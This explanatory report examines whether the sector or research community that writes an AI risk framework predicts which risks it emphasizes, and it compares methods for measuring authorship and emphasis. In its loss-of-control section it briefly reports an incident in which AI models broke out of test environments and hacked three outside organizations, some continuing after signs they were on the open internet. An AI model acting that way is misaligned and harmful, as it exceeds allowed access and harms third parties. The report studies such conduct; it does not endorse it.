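# How authorship by industry, academia and government shapes which risks AI risk frameworks emphasize

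## AI risk frameworks and the claim that authors shape them

An AI risk framework is a document that lists or classifies ways in which artificial intelligence could cause harm. It may be a table in a research paper, a company policy or a passage in a law. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of risk from the Society for Risk Analysis. The definition is broad and counts as an AI risk the possibility of any unfortunate occurrence connected with developing or deploying AI. The repository is the largest review of such frameworks. It sorts the contents of 74 frameworks into 24 categories, from unfair discrimination to environmental harm.

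Companies, universities, nonprofit organizations and governments all write frameworks, and the results can look quite unlike one another.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, prioritizes testing the company's models for three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) compared this list with the repository's 24 categories and found that OpenAI had not prioritized 21 of them, including discrimination and privacy.

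*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), from the University of California, Berkeley, classifies society-scale harms by accountability. Its decision tree starts with whether any unified group is accountable for creating the technology. If so, it branches on whether the creators expected a major impact, foresaw a substantial risk, meant harm, and were acting for a state. The six end points run from harm that no one in particular caused to weapons in the hands of governments. An example of the first is the 2010 "flash crash", in which interacting trading algorithms wiped out over a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

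The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, employs the lead author of a third example. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 86 academic documents and drew 13 categories from them. They list the categories alphabetically, because they think the relative importance of the risks may vary with context and time. Control comes first, then democracy and discrimination, and warfare comes last. (Several of the co-authors work at universities and one at Google Research, so this is a nonprofit's framework only in part.)

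The European Union's AI Act gives a government's list of risks in Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's articles. The list includes major accidents, damage to democratic processes, chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, harmful bias and disinformation.

### Four kinds of risk

The claim about authors turns on four kinds of risk, which need definitions before anyone can count them.

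Misuse is harm from people who deliberately use AI to do damage. For example, a scammer might use an AI system to get money by impersonating someone the victim trusts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds the condition that the user acts against the developer's intent. A government that builds an AI weapon and fires it as designed is therefore not misusing it by DeepMind's definition, but this report uses the broader definition, which includes such cases.

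Fairness harm comes from AI that treats, represents or serves some groups worse than others. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the facial recognition tool that British police forces use to search the Police National Database. At one of the tool's lower settings, the rate of false matches was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases. Emily Keaney, deputy head of the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, called this "historical bias" in the office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) and said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, says it has bought a new algorithm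 with no statistically significant bias.

Societal harm is harm to shared conditions such as employment, public information or the distribution of power. American payroll records offer a possible example. The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) finds that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed occupations. It finds no such shortfall among experienced workers and no widespread job displacement across the economy. If AI caused this shortfall, the harm has so far fallen on people at the start of their working lives.

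Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against human intentions and cannot easily be corrected. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken out of test environments and hacked three outside organizations. According to ABC News, in *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), the models were told to find secret information hidden in another network. Their instructions wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access, because Anthropic and the firm running the tests had misunderstood each other. Older models kept going after they had gathered evidence that they were on the open internet, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic reports no sign that any model pursued a goal of its own.

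This is a mild and arguably borderline case. The models did the task they were given in the test, but against the wrong targets. Still, nobody at Anthropic wanted those organizations hacked, none of the victims noticed, and the company found the incidents only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs.

The four kinds of risk overlap. A fairness harm can grow into a societal one, as in one of the fictional stories in Critch and Russell's paper. It begins with employers who screen applicants by asking an algorithm who is likely to be arrested. People who resemble past offenders lose work, some steal to get by, the police consult the same algorithm, and the arrests feed back into its predictions. Misuse and loss of control are hard to separate because both can depend on the same capability. Slattery and colleagues have a category for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or deception, and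 they note that the resulting harm may come from malicious people, AI systems with aims of their own, or malfunction. A company that tests whether its model can break into computer networks is guarding against both criminals and incidents like Anthropic's. A reader who counts every such test as a guard against misuse alone will overstate how much companies care about misuse in particular.

### Document types

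Frameworks also differ in the job they do.

- A research taxonomy is a classification that researchers publish to put a field in order, as Critch and Russell did.
- A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards; most of them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), focus on weapons of mass destruction, advanced hacking and advanced autonomous behavior.
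- A usage policy is a company's set of rules on what customers may not do with its AI, and OpenAI's, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes, describes prohibited uses without describing appropriate ones.
- Ethics principles are statements of values, such as fairness or transparency, that an organization adopts voluntarily.
- A law is binding, and the risks it names can carry duties for the companies it covers.

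A document's type can determine much of its content regardless of the author's outlook. A usage policy tells customers how to behave, so it will mostly cover misuse. Comparing a company's usage policy with a professor's taxonomy therefore means comparing documents with different purposes as well as different authors.

### The claim

People often say that a framework's authorship predicts its emphasis, meaning the weight it gives one risk relative to others. According to this claim, companies stress misuse, academics stress fairness and societal harm, and safety researchers stress loss of control.

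The parts of the claim about academics and safety researchers have a good deal of scholarship behind them. Most of it contrasts two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety, each defined by shared problems, methods and venues, whoever employs its members. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes safety researchers as treating the alignment of AI with human values as a problem of control, and ethics researchers as treating it as one of justice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers and found a similar contrast, with ethics research long focused on injustice and tangible harms and safety research mainly on anticipating what capable systems might do. They also found considerable common ground on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

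In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Part of this gap follows from how Silva and Oduro defined the two groups. They defined ethics papers as research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, which selects for papers that mention such harms, and safety papers as research on securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mostly avoid this problem on the ethics side because they took every paper from two ethics conferences, whatever its subject.

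The third part of the claim risks the same circularity more generally. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) collects definitions of the field that put catastrophic or existential harm first, and argues against drawing any sharp boundary on that basis. Under the narrow definitions, "safety researchers stress loss of control" is nearly true by definition. It is a finding only if safety researchers are identified by something other than their subject matter, such as where they work or publish.

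The part about companies is less well supported. OpenAI's three priorities fit it fairly well, except for self-improvement. But Silva and Oduro describe the frontier safety frameworks as converging on weapons, hacking and loss of control together, and DeepMind's stated strategy covers both misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend). Other company documents show a different pattern. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, read the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that 85% of those developing general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination as a risk, while 15% acknowledged misalignment.

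Another problem with the claim is that its categories of author overlap. "Company" and "academic" refer to the kind of organization behind a document, while "safety researcher" refers to a research community, so one person can be both an academic and a safety researcher. Critch and Russell are both, since they worked at a university, in a center devoted to making AI compatible with human interests. Under the claim, they should stress fairness and societal harm as academics but loss of control as safety researchers, and there is no way to tell which should prevail. Their paper does some of each, since it warns of human extinction and also counts racism, misinformation and other injustice among the things that weaken a civilization.

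The claim does not link governments to any particular risk, and Recital 110 gives no basis for such a link, since it includes risks of all four kinds. No prediction therefore follows from the claim about a large class of documents, including the only ones with legal force.

### Three questions in one

People who repeat the claim that authors shape AI risk frameworks usually mean that authors emphasize the risks that suit their interests, and that readers should be suspicious. The claim raises three questions: whether emphasis differs by author, why it differs, and whether the difference should lower a reader's trust. Answering one does not settle the others.

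OpenAI's framework singles out three capabilities, but why it does so is open to argument. OpenAI says it picked risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. Biased hiring would probably fail that test, since it is an old harm that builds up gradually. A critic could reply that a company has an incentive to choose criteria that excuse it from measuring the harms of products it already sells. Either explanation would lead to the same list, so the list alone is not enough to tell which is right. Financial interests are also unlikely to be the full explanation. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) counts them among the causes of the split between the ethics and safety communities but calls it simplistic to treat them as the only one.

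Whether a framework can be trusted is a separate question, because self-interested authors can describe every risk they list accurately, and disinterested authors can overlook many risks.

### What a single framework leaves out

The 74 frameworks that Slattery and colleagues synthesized cover, on average, 8 of the 24 risk categories. The narrowest covers one and the broadest covers 20. If a product team uses a typical framework as its checklist, nothing on it will prompt the team to consider the other 16 categories or show that they are missing.

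If the claim about authors were right, readers could tell from who wrote a framework which risk categories to look for elsewhere. This could not help with risks that almost all frameworks leave out. Only 7% of the frameworks include the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, and 3% include the welfare of AI systems.

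## How author type and emphasis are measured

Authorship can guide readers to a framework's gaps only if it correlates with the risks the framework emphasizes. To test this, a researcher has to categorize each document's author and quantify how much weight the document gives each risk. There are several ways to do both, and the choice of method can determine whether the same documents support or contradict the claim.

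### Sector and research community

An author's type has two parts, sector and research community. Sector is the kind of organization behind a document: a company, university, government body or non-governmental organization (NGO). Research communities, such as AI safety or AI ethics, cut across sectors.

Safety researchers work in universities, companies and nonprofits. Critch and Russell are academics, Google DeepMind's approach to the safety of advanced AI comes from a company, and the Center for AI Safety, which published a well-known overview of catastrophic risks in 2023, is a nonprofit. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that concern about existential risk spread through company laboratories and eventually reached universities, by way of centers such as the one at Berkeley where Critch and Russell worked.

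A fair comparison would therefore classify documents by both sector and community. If safety researchers at companies and universities emphasized different risks, sector might explain the difference, since both groups belong to the same community. But this kind of comparison needs many documents. In April 2025 the repository of Slattery and colleagues had 65, of which only 15 came from companies. Dividing those 15 among safety, ethics and neither would leave very few in each category.

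Readers can usually find an author's sector on the title page, but community takes more work. The two authors of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* used keywords. They drew up 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, and gave each paper a score:

$$\text{safety score} = \frac{\text{safety terms matched}}{\text{safety terms matched} + \text{ethics terms matched}}$$

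A paper that scores 1 is classed as pure safety, one that scores 0 as pure ethics, and any other as mixed, even if it has nine safety terms and one ethics term. Only 9.5% of the 6,442 papers are mixed. But an author's score combines the scores of all their papers, and 51% of authors with at least two papers are mixed.

The same study found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. This is hard to reconcile with so many mixed authors, unless the calculation excluded them or assigned each of them to one community. The separate figures for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%) do combine to 83.1% on that assumption, so the overall figure probably makes the two communities look more separate than they are.

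Using keywords to identify communities also makes the measurement circular again, because the list of safety terms includes "loss of control", which is itself one of the risks. Co-authorship is better evidence of community for this purpose because it does not depend directly on which risks a paper names.

### Rules for assigning a sector

Slattery and colleagues classified each document by the affiliation of its corresponding author, the person who answers questions about a paper. They counted 35 of the 65 documents as coming from universities, 15 from industry and 15 from governments, international organizations or NGOs. (Their list of documents gives the first author's affiliation instead, but the totals are the same.) This method is quick and assigns every document to exactly one sector, but it ignores the affiliations of any other authors.

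Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, studied 112 documents on AI ethics and assigned each to a sector based on the first organization listed. They counted universities as NGOs because both produced similar documents, in similar ways and with similar goals. They also left out most traditional academic research because they wanted authoritative statements of organizations' principles. Their NGO results therefore cannot show whether academics stress fairness and societal harm. Some sector assignments were debatable, but the main results hardly changed when Schiff and colleagues moved a small number of organizations to other sectors.

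Strauss and colleagues split each paper among its authors' institutions:

$$\text{institution's credit} = \frac{\text{authors from that institution}}{\text{all authors of the paper}}$$

If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. This suits computer science, where a paper may have dozens of authors from many institutions. But every author counts equally, even if one led the work and another ran a single experiment.

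The method also needs a rule for people with two affiliations. Strauss and colleagues tracked five companies and six American universities, and they gave each author one affiliation. If an author listed any of those eleven institutions, they used it even when another affiliation came first. A professor at Oxford with a second post at Google DeepMind would be counted only under DeepMind.

Splitting credit for papers changes the totals a good deal. When Strauss and colleagues counted whole papers, they found 795 on safety and reliability from universities and 383 from companies. With fractional credit, the same papers gave totals of 438 and 255, so the universities' total fell from 2.1 times the companies' to 1.7 times.

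The April 2025 version of the repository paper shows how the three rules differ in practice, because its ten authors come from more than one sector. Five worked at MIT and two at Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI risks. The other three listed, between them, the University of Queensland, KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and Ready Research, a research group.

| Whose rule | Deciding fact | Result |
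|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | The corresponding author works at MIT | University |
| Schiff and colleagues | MIT is the first organization | NGO |
| Strauss and colleagues | Five of the ten authors work at MIT | Half a university paper, no company paper |

The company share is zero in the last row because Harmony Intelligence is not one of the five companies Strauss and colleagues tracked. If they had tracked every institution, universities would be credited with 0.6 of the paper, Harmony Intelligence with 0.2, and the Future of Life Institute and Ready Research with 0.1 each.

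The corresponding-author rule is fragile in a different way. If one of the two Harmony Intelligence employees had been the contact, the same paper would have counted as industry. Contacts do change between versions. The version that Slattery and colleagues published in 2026 names a contact at the University of Queensland, which leaves the sector unchanged only because Queensland is also a university.

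### Hard cases

Slattery and colleagues list *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022) under industry because its first author is Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind. Schiff and colleagues would call it private if they had included research papers, and Strauss and colleagues would credit DeepMind with its share of the authors. Yet the paper appeared at a leading conference on fairness and accountability. It begins with discrimination, hate speech and exclusion, and malicious uses come fourth among its six areas. It can therefore correctly be counted as evidence against the idea that companies stress misuse, if papers are sorted by sector, or for the idea that ethics researchers stress fairness, if they are sorted by community.

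Critch and Russell both worked at Berkeley, so their paper counts as a university document under the corresponding-author rule and as one whole Berkeley paper under the fractional rule. Under the first-organization rule, it counts as an NGO document. None of these results shows that they belong to the safety community. When classed as university work, their paper, which warns of human extinction, would appear in the same column of a sector table as university research on biased algorithms.

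Classification mistakes can make this worse. Slattery and colleagues list the Center for AI Safety's overview under "University", although the center is a nonprofit. One such error hardly matters among 35 university documents, but if the aim is to find out whether universities stress fairness, errors of this kind all bias the answer in the same direction.

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* from academics after a 2023 summit in Britain, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chaired it. Slattery and colleagues classify the 2024 edition under NGOs because they list it with Bengio's research institute, Mila, and the 2025 edition under universities because they list it with the Université de Montréal. Neither edition counts as a government document. Under the first-organization rule, the report's author type would depend on whether the British government,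 which published it, counts as an author. Under the fractional rule, governments would get credit only for the writers they employ.

Leaving out the governments omits relevant information, since whoever commissions a report can set its subject even if academics write every word. The change from NGO to university is harder to defend, because the chair and the commissioning governments stayed the same. The repository also classifies two versions of a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, differently. It lists the first version, 0.5, as an NGO document, but lists version 1.0 as an industry document because its first author worked at the chip company NVIDIA.

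The repository is itself a university study with a philanthropic funder. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety research, paid for the work. Slattery and colleagues write that the funder had no role in the study's design or in the collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data. There is no reason to doubt this, but a funder can also influence a field earlier, by choosing which proposals to support. None of the three rules accounts for funding.

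Funding is better recorded as a separate entry in the data, alongside sector, community and any commissioning body. Reclassifying the repository as philanthropic would be a mistake, since MIT researchers still did much of the work. With a separate entry, a researcher could check whether documents with the same funder resemble one another more than documents from the same sector do. The entry would also be useful for work critical of the industry. Strauss and colleagues, who find large gaps in company research, had support from three foundations, including the Omidyar Network.

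### Presence, count and share

Suppose document A lists 4 risks, 2 of which are misuse, and document B lists 40, 8 of which are misuse. It is not obvious which document emphasizes misuse more.

The simplest measure is presence, which is whether a document mentions a risk at all. A and B both mention misuse, so they tie. By count, B is ahead with 8 entries against 2. Share gives the opposite answer:

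$$\text{share of a risk} = \frac{\text{entries on that risk}}{\text{all entries in the document}}$$

Misuse accounts for 2 of the 4 entries in framework A (50%) and 8 of the 40 in framework B (20%). Share is the best measure here because the claim about authors concerns the weight of one risk relative to others, while a count mostly reflects the framework's length.

Presence is also the basis of coverage, which describes a whole document:

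$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{categories with at least one mention}}{\text{categories in the coding scheme}}$$

A document that mentions 8 of the repository's 24 categories has a coverage of 8, or 33%. Coverage helps find gaps, but it doesn't show which of the 8 categories the author cares about most. Presence and coverage also tend to favor long documents, which have more room for passing mentions. In Schiff and colleagues' collection, company documents averaged 14 pages and NGO documents averaged 46.

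In real data too, which risk appears to get more attention can depend on the measure. In the April 2025 version of the repository, exposure to toxic content accounts for more of the entries than unfair discrimination (8% versus 6%), but it appears in fewer documents (33% versus 63%).

Documents from the same type of author can be combined by pooling their entries or by averaging their shares. If A and B both came from companies, pooling would show that 10 of 44 entries, or 23%, concern misuse, while averaging the two shares would give 35%. Pooling gives the longest documents the most influence, while averaging counts a list of four risks as much as a list of forty. Averaging is usually better for a question about authors, because under pooling one company's very long document could largely determine the result for the whole industry.

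One weakness of share is that it depends on how finely an author divides a subject, so the same level of concern can produce different shares. In DeepMind's taxonomy, misinformation is one of the six areas (17%) but contains only 2 of the 20 narrower risks that Slattery and colleagues reproduce from the taxonomy (10%).

Each category's share of entries also depends on who sorts them. AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or malicious use, but the repository allows only one. A single reviewer made each decision, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people extract and code the risks would reduce bias and error. They did not record how likely or severe each risk is. Student plagiarism and nuclear weapons both fall under malicious use in their scheme, and an entry on either counts the same.

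### Depth, position and action

A depth score is an attempt to tell serious discussion from a passing mention. Schiff and colleagues gave each of 25 ethics topics a 0 if it was absent from a document, a 1 if it was minor and a 2 if it was substantive. A topic counted as substantive if it had its own section or principle. It also counted if the document did at least two of three things: define the topic, explain why it matters, or discuss what to do about it. The depth of a whole document is the average:

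$$\text{depth} = \frac{\text{sum of the scores for all 25 topics}}{25}$$

Because absent topics count as zeros, this average mixes depth with coverage. A document that covers 10 topics substantively and omits the rest scores 20/25, or 0.8, the same as one that mentions 20 topics in passing. Schiff and colleagues noticed this, and when they excluded absent topics, the differences between sectors nearly disappeared.

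For a single risk, a score of 0, 1 or 2 is more informative than whether a document mentions the risk, but the top score covers a wide range of emphasis. A document with one good section on misuse gets a 2, and so does a document entirely about misuse. The scores are also relative to a document's length, so one clear sentence in a one-page code can get a 2. This is fair to short documents, but it means the score does not measure how much an author wrote.

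Position is where a risk comes in the document, for example its rank in a list. Authors often put what matters most to them first, but they can have other reasons for an order. Control comes first in the list by Uuk and colleagues only because the list is alphabetical. DeepMind's taxonomy may put discrimination first because the evidence for it was stronger, not because its authors thought it worse. The taxonomy marks all four discrimination risks as already observed, but three of the four malicious uses as only anticipated.

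The strictest measure of emphasis is whether a document requires action on a risk, such as a test, a safeguard or a ban. A company can mention a dozen risks in an introduction and then test for only three. If all 8 misuse entries in document B required a test and neither of the 2 in document A required any action, B would emphasize misuse more by this measure, even though misuse makes up a smaller share of its entries.

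But this comparison is fair only between documents that can impose requirements. If A were a professor's taxonomy, it would score zero on action for every risk, however serious the professor thought the risk was, because a research paper can't require anyone to act. The action score therefore works well for comparing one company's safety framework with another's, or with a law, but poorly for comparing companies with academics.

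## Ethics principles compared by sector

Ethics principles allow a fairer comparison between sectors than most other documents, because governments, companies and NGOs all published them in large numbers in the late 2010s.

Schiff and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They screened 224 documents and kept 112, from 25 countries, that appeared between January 2016 and July 2019. Public bodies issued 54 of these, NGOs 32, and private organizations, mostly companies, 26.

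Earlier reviews typically reduced such documents to five to ten principles and examined how far their authors agreed. Schiff and colleagues also looked for disagreement, so they used 25 narrower topics. For example, they separated the psychological harms of social media from the harm that misinformation does to democracy. Two people separately scored every document 0, 1 or 2 on each topic, and the team spent more than 40 hours settling differences. The first author scored all 112 documents, which kept standards from drifting between pairs of scorers.

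The scorers gave credit sparingly. A statement that AI may harm some groups more than others counted toward the topic of inequality, but it counted toward vulnerable populations only if the document named such a group. The team was still removing, merging and renaming topics after scoring had begun, which is less reassuring.

All three sectors emphasized the same five topics: social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability. This overlap counts somewhat against the claim that authorship shapes what a document emphasizes. If every sector stresses fairness, readers can't infer much about who wrote a document from its emphasis on fairness.

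### Breadth and depth

The sectors differed more in how many topics they covered (breadth) and in their average score across all 25 topics (depth).

| | Public | NGO | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
| Mean breadth (out of 25) | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Mean depth (out of 2) | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Depth per topic covered | 1.54 | 1.65 | 1.58 |
| Mean length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |

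On both breadth and depth, private documents fell about one standard deviation below the mean for the whole collection. It would be easy to conclude that companies both raised fewer issues and treated them more superficially. But depth counts absent topics as zeros. The fourth row of the table removes that effect:

$$\text{depth per topic covered} = \frac{25 \times \text{mean depth}}{\text{mean breadth}}$$

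For private documents, the mean depth per covered topic is 25 × 0.76 / 12, or 1.58, which falls between the other two sectors. If companies had covered 16.6 topics as thoroughly as they covered their 12, their overall mean depth would have been 1.05, slightly above that of public bodies. Their lower overall depth therefore comes almost entirely from covering fewer topics.

Schiff and colleagues report a similar calculation in a footnote, with averages of about 1.5 to 1.63 for the three sectors. These averages are a better guide to what the scores mean than the interpretation in the paper's main text, where they treat the lower depth of private documents as a possible sign of superficial engagement.

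The scorers allowed for a document's length, so companies could score similarly to other groups while writing less about each topic. Dividing mean length by mean breadth gives about 1.2 pages per topic for private-sector documents, 2.3 for public-sector ones and 3 for those from NGOs.

### The problem of length

Length could also explain some of the breadth gap, since the shorter company documents had less room for extra topics. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that length may account for some of their findings, but their regressions relate breadth and depth to one factor at a time, so they can't separate the effect of sector from that of document length.

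The number of topics a document covers probably does not rise in proportion to its length. NGO documents were more than three times as long as private ones but covered only 29% more topics, presumably because authors raise their main concerns early and use the extra pages to elaborate. A better test would compare documents of similar length from different sectors. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues have made their scores in *AI Ethics Global Document Collection* available to anyone with a free account, so another researcher could add page counts and make this comparison.

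Adjusting for document length would remove some of the real difference between authors along with the distortion, because authors choose how much to write. A company with more to say about AI ethics could have published a longer document.

Schiff and colleagues recorded how open each document's drafting process was, from "closed" (one organization or a small committee) to "participatory" (many people or several organizations, perhaps with workshops or public comment). About three quarters of public-sector documents came from open or partly open processes, and half came from the most participatory kind. NGO documents were similar, while about three quarters of private-sector documents came from closed processes.

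More than half of public-sector documents discussed how a particular law applied to AI, compared with a third of NGO documents and a fifth of private-sector ones.

Both differences are large but unsurprising, since governments hold consultations and write laws. But a short document also has little room for legal analysis or an account of how it was drafted. The scorers judged participation only from the documents themselves, so a company that consulted widely but didn't mention it would count as closed. Documents from closed processes tended to cover fewer topics. Schiff and colleagues think narrow participation may have narrowed the content, but they call the correlation inconclusive, and document length could also explain it.

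### Priorities in each sector

Breadth is a poor measure of which risks an author stresses. To measure that, Schiff and colleagues compared each topic's average score and its rank among the 25 topics within a sector. The rank is closer to what the claim means by emphasis. Suppose fairness scores 1.4 among companies and 1.6 among NGOs, but ranks third for companies and sixth for NGOs. Companies would then give fairness more weight relative to their other topics, even though NGOs would discuss it more.

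Companies did give high relative priority to bias and fairness. They also favored transparency, consent and autonomy, and deception and manipulation, and they ranked social responsibility and trust higher than the other sectors did. Misuse is missing from this list. It was NGOs that paid more attention to "misuse and hostile use", as they also did to accountability, misinformation and explainability. (One explanation that Schiff and colleagues offer for the companies' choices is that they prefer problems with a technical fix.)

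This result is close to the opposite of what the claim predicts for companies. Companies may have trailed NGOs on misuse partly because NGOs covered more topics in general and would tend to score higher on any one of them. Even if so, the result is not evidence that companies stressed misuse.

This collection of documents leaves out most academic research, so we can't use it to properly test the part of the claim about academics. NGOs, the group that includes universities, did pay more attention to bias and fairness than public bodies, which loosely fits the claim.

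The clearest result on societal harm concerns public bodies, which the claim leaves out. They put far more weight on unemployment and economic growth than companies did, and visibly more than NGOs did. This may not show greater concern about societal harm, because economic growth is a goal rather than a harm, and Schiff and colleagues found no matching rise in attention to inequality or human rights. The collection also includes national AI strategies, such as those of Finland, India and Malta. Governments write these partly to promote their economies, so document type may explain some of the emphasis, even in a collection meant to be about ethics.

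Loss of control hardly appeared. The nearest topic, "artificial general intelligence and existential threats", was among the least discussed of the 25. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Authors who brought the topic up mostly called the danger uncertain or unrealistic, and Schiff and colleagues cite a 2016 White House report and a 2018 report from an Austrian government council as examples. The study sorted authors only by sector, so it can't show whether safety researchers were an exception. If they were, they were too few in any sector to make the topic prominent.

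### Other reviews that record the issuer

Several other reviews note who issued each document, but only some use this information to compare contents.

In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) compared the contents of 27 sets of principles: 13 from academia, nonprofits and other NGOs, 10 from industry and 4 from governments. They counted terms for ten topics, using hand-picked keywords and words that a language model placed close in meaning, so that a search for "fairness" also found "unfair".

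Companies wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security. Governments wrote more about security, and less about accountability than academia did. Zeng and colleagues had no topic for misuse. The closest was security, whose keywords included "cyberattack" and "hacks". The low security figure for companies is only weak evidence against the idea that they stress misuse, because a company may also write about security when it promises to protect customers' data.

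The bigger weakness is the small sample. One unusual document can change an average over four government documents a lot. Three pairs of sectors and ten topics also allow 30 comparisons. At the 5% significance level that Zeng and colleagues used, one or two would look significant by chance even if the sectors were identical.

Their grouping is also debatable. They put the Information Technology Industry Council, an industry association, with academia and nonprofits, and OpenAI with industry, though they note that it described itself as a nonprofit research company. They also acknowledge that keywords can be ambiguous, since "race" can refer to an arms race in one document and to racial bias in another.

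Their results agree with those of Schiff and colleagues in that most of the 27 proposals did not address AGI or superintelligence. One that did discuss highly advanced systems, the Asilomar AI Principles, urges caution about AI systems that improve themselves. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit closely associated with AI safety, so the document fits the claim about safety researchers, though it is only one example.

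The largest of these reviews covers 200 documents from 37 countries. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, identified 17 groups of principles and reported the most common one for three kinds of issuer:

- 89.5% of government documents called for transparency.
- 87.5% of company documents called for reliability, a group that also includes safety, security and trustworthiness.
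- 88.2% of documents from civil society organizations called for fairness.

Fairness is the top principle for civil society but not for companies, which supports the claim slightly at most. The article reports only the top principle in each sector, so up to 87.5% of company documents could also have called for fairness, in which case the sectors would barely differ on it. Comparing the sectors requires the percentage for every principle in each one, which can be worked out from the underlying public data.

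Corrêa and colleagues also classified the 200 documents in their review by whether they dealt mainly with short-term problems, long-term problems or both. Only three (1.5%) focused mainly on the long term. They associate academic institutions with the long term, at 66%, which must mean that academic institutions issued two of those three documents. Those two are only 8% of the 25 documents that academic institutions issued, so the 66% figure doesn't mean that two thirds of academic documents concerned long-term risks.

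Companies issued 33% of the 94 documents on short-term problems, or about 31 documents. That is 65% of the 48 company documents in the collection, compared with 47% of all documents. Companies therefore concentrated on short-term problems more than other issuers did. Corrêa and colleagues give algorithmic discrimination, opacity, privacy and legal accountability as examples of these problems, so the category includes fairness but is too broad to show how much attention companies gave it.

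The 2022 preprint of the same review, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues), also repeats a comparison from Fjeld and colleagues' study of 36 documents. In that study, 88% of private documents invoked human rights, compared with 46% of government ones. The study had only 8 private and 13 government documents, so these percentages represent seven and six documents. They still don't support the idea that companies avoid mentioning human rights.

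### Counting issuers and studying one sector

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 AI ethics documents, including 19 from companies, 18 from government agencies and 9 from academic and research institutions. They report how many documents endorsed each principle (68 mentioned justice and fairness, for example) but don't break these totals down by type of issuer. Their review is often cited for finding wide agreement on a handful of principles, but sectors could still differ greatly despite agreement across the whole collection.

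They note in passing that public bodies particularly emphasize the labor market, which Schiff and colleagues also found. They also note that technical solutions for transparency came mainly from companies, while proposals for audits came mainly from data protection offices and nonprofits.

Jobin and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that companies referred to discrimination much less than to fairness and unwanted bias. This may qualify the finding that companies gave fairness high priority. An engineer can treat bias as a flaw in a dataset, while discrimination harms people and is often illegal. Schiff and colleagues scored "bias and fairness" as one topic, so a company that promised cleaner data and an NGO that demanded legal remedies could have received the same score.

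Only one title in their list of documents names misuse, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its issuers include Oxford and Cambridge universities, research centers on existential risk, a think tank, a digital rights group and OpenAI. Most of them are not companies, which is a small piece of evidence that concern about misuse did not come from industry alone.

A University of Tokyo working paper, *Evaluation of Document Similarity between Corporate AI Ethics Guideline and UNESCO's AI* (Suzuki, 2023), covers newer documents but only one sector. Suzuki collected guidelines from 49 technology companies between December 2022 and April 2023 and used a language model to score how close each guideline was in meaning to ten principles that UNESCO adopted in 2021. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match. The technology company NEC funded the work.

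Privacy had the highest average, at 0.70, and sustainability the lowest, at 0.56. Fairness came eighth of the ten, at 0.63. Sustainability was the worst match for 35 of the 49 companies. UNESCO's concept of sustainability includes social, cultural and economic effects as well as environmental ones, so the result fits the earlier finding that companies paid little attention to unemployment.

Suzuki's study and the one by Schiff and colleagues measured different things, so the low ranking of fairness in the first does not necessarily contradict its high priority in the second. A company could write at length about fairness and still score low with Suzuki's method if its terms differed from UNESCO's. Suzuki also found that a guideline that matched UNESCO on one principle usually matched it on the rest, with an average correlation of 0.87 between scores. This suggests that the scores partly reflect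 something general about a document, such as its style or level of detail. The scores also can't show whether companies differ from other kinds of organizations, because the study had no government or NGO documents for comparison.

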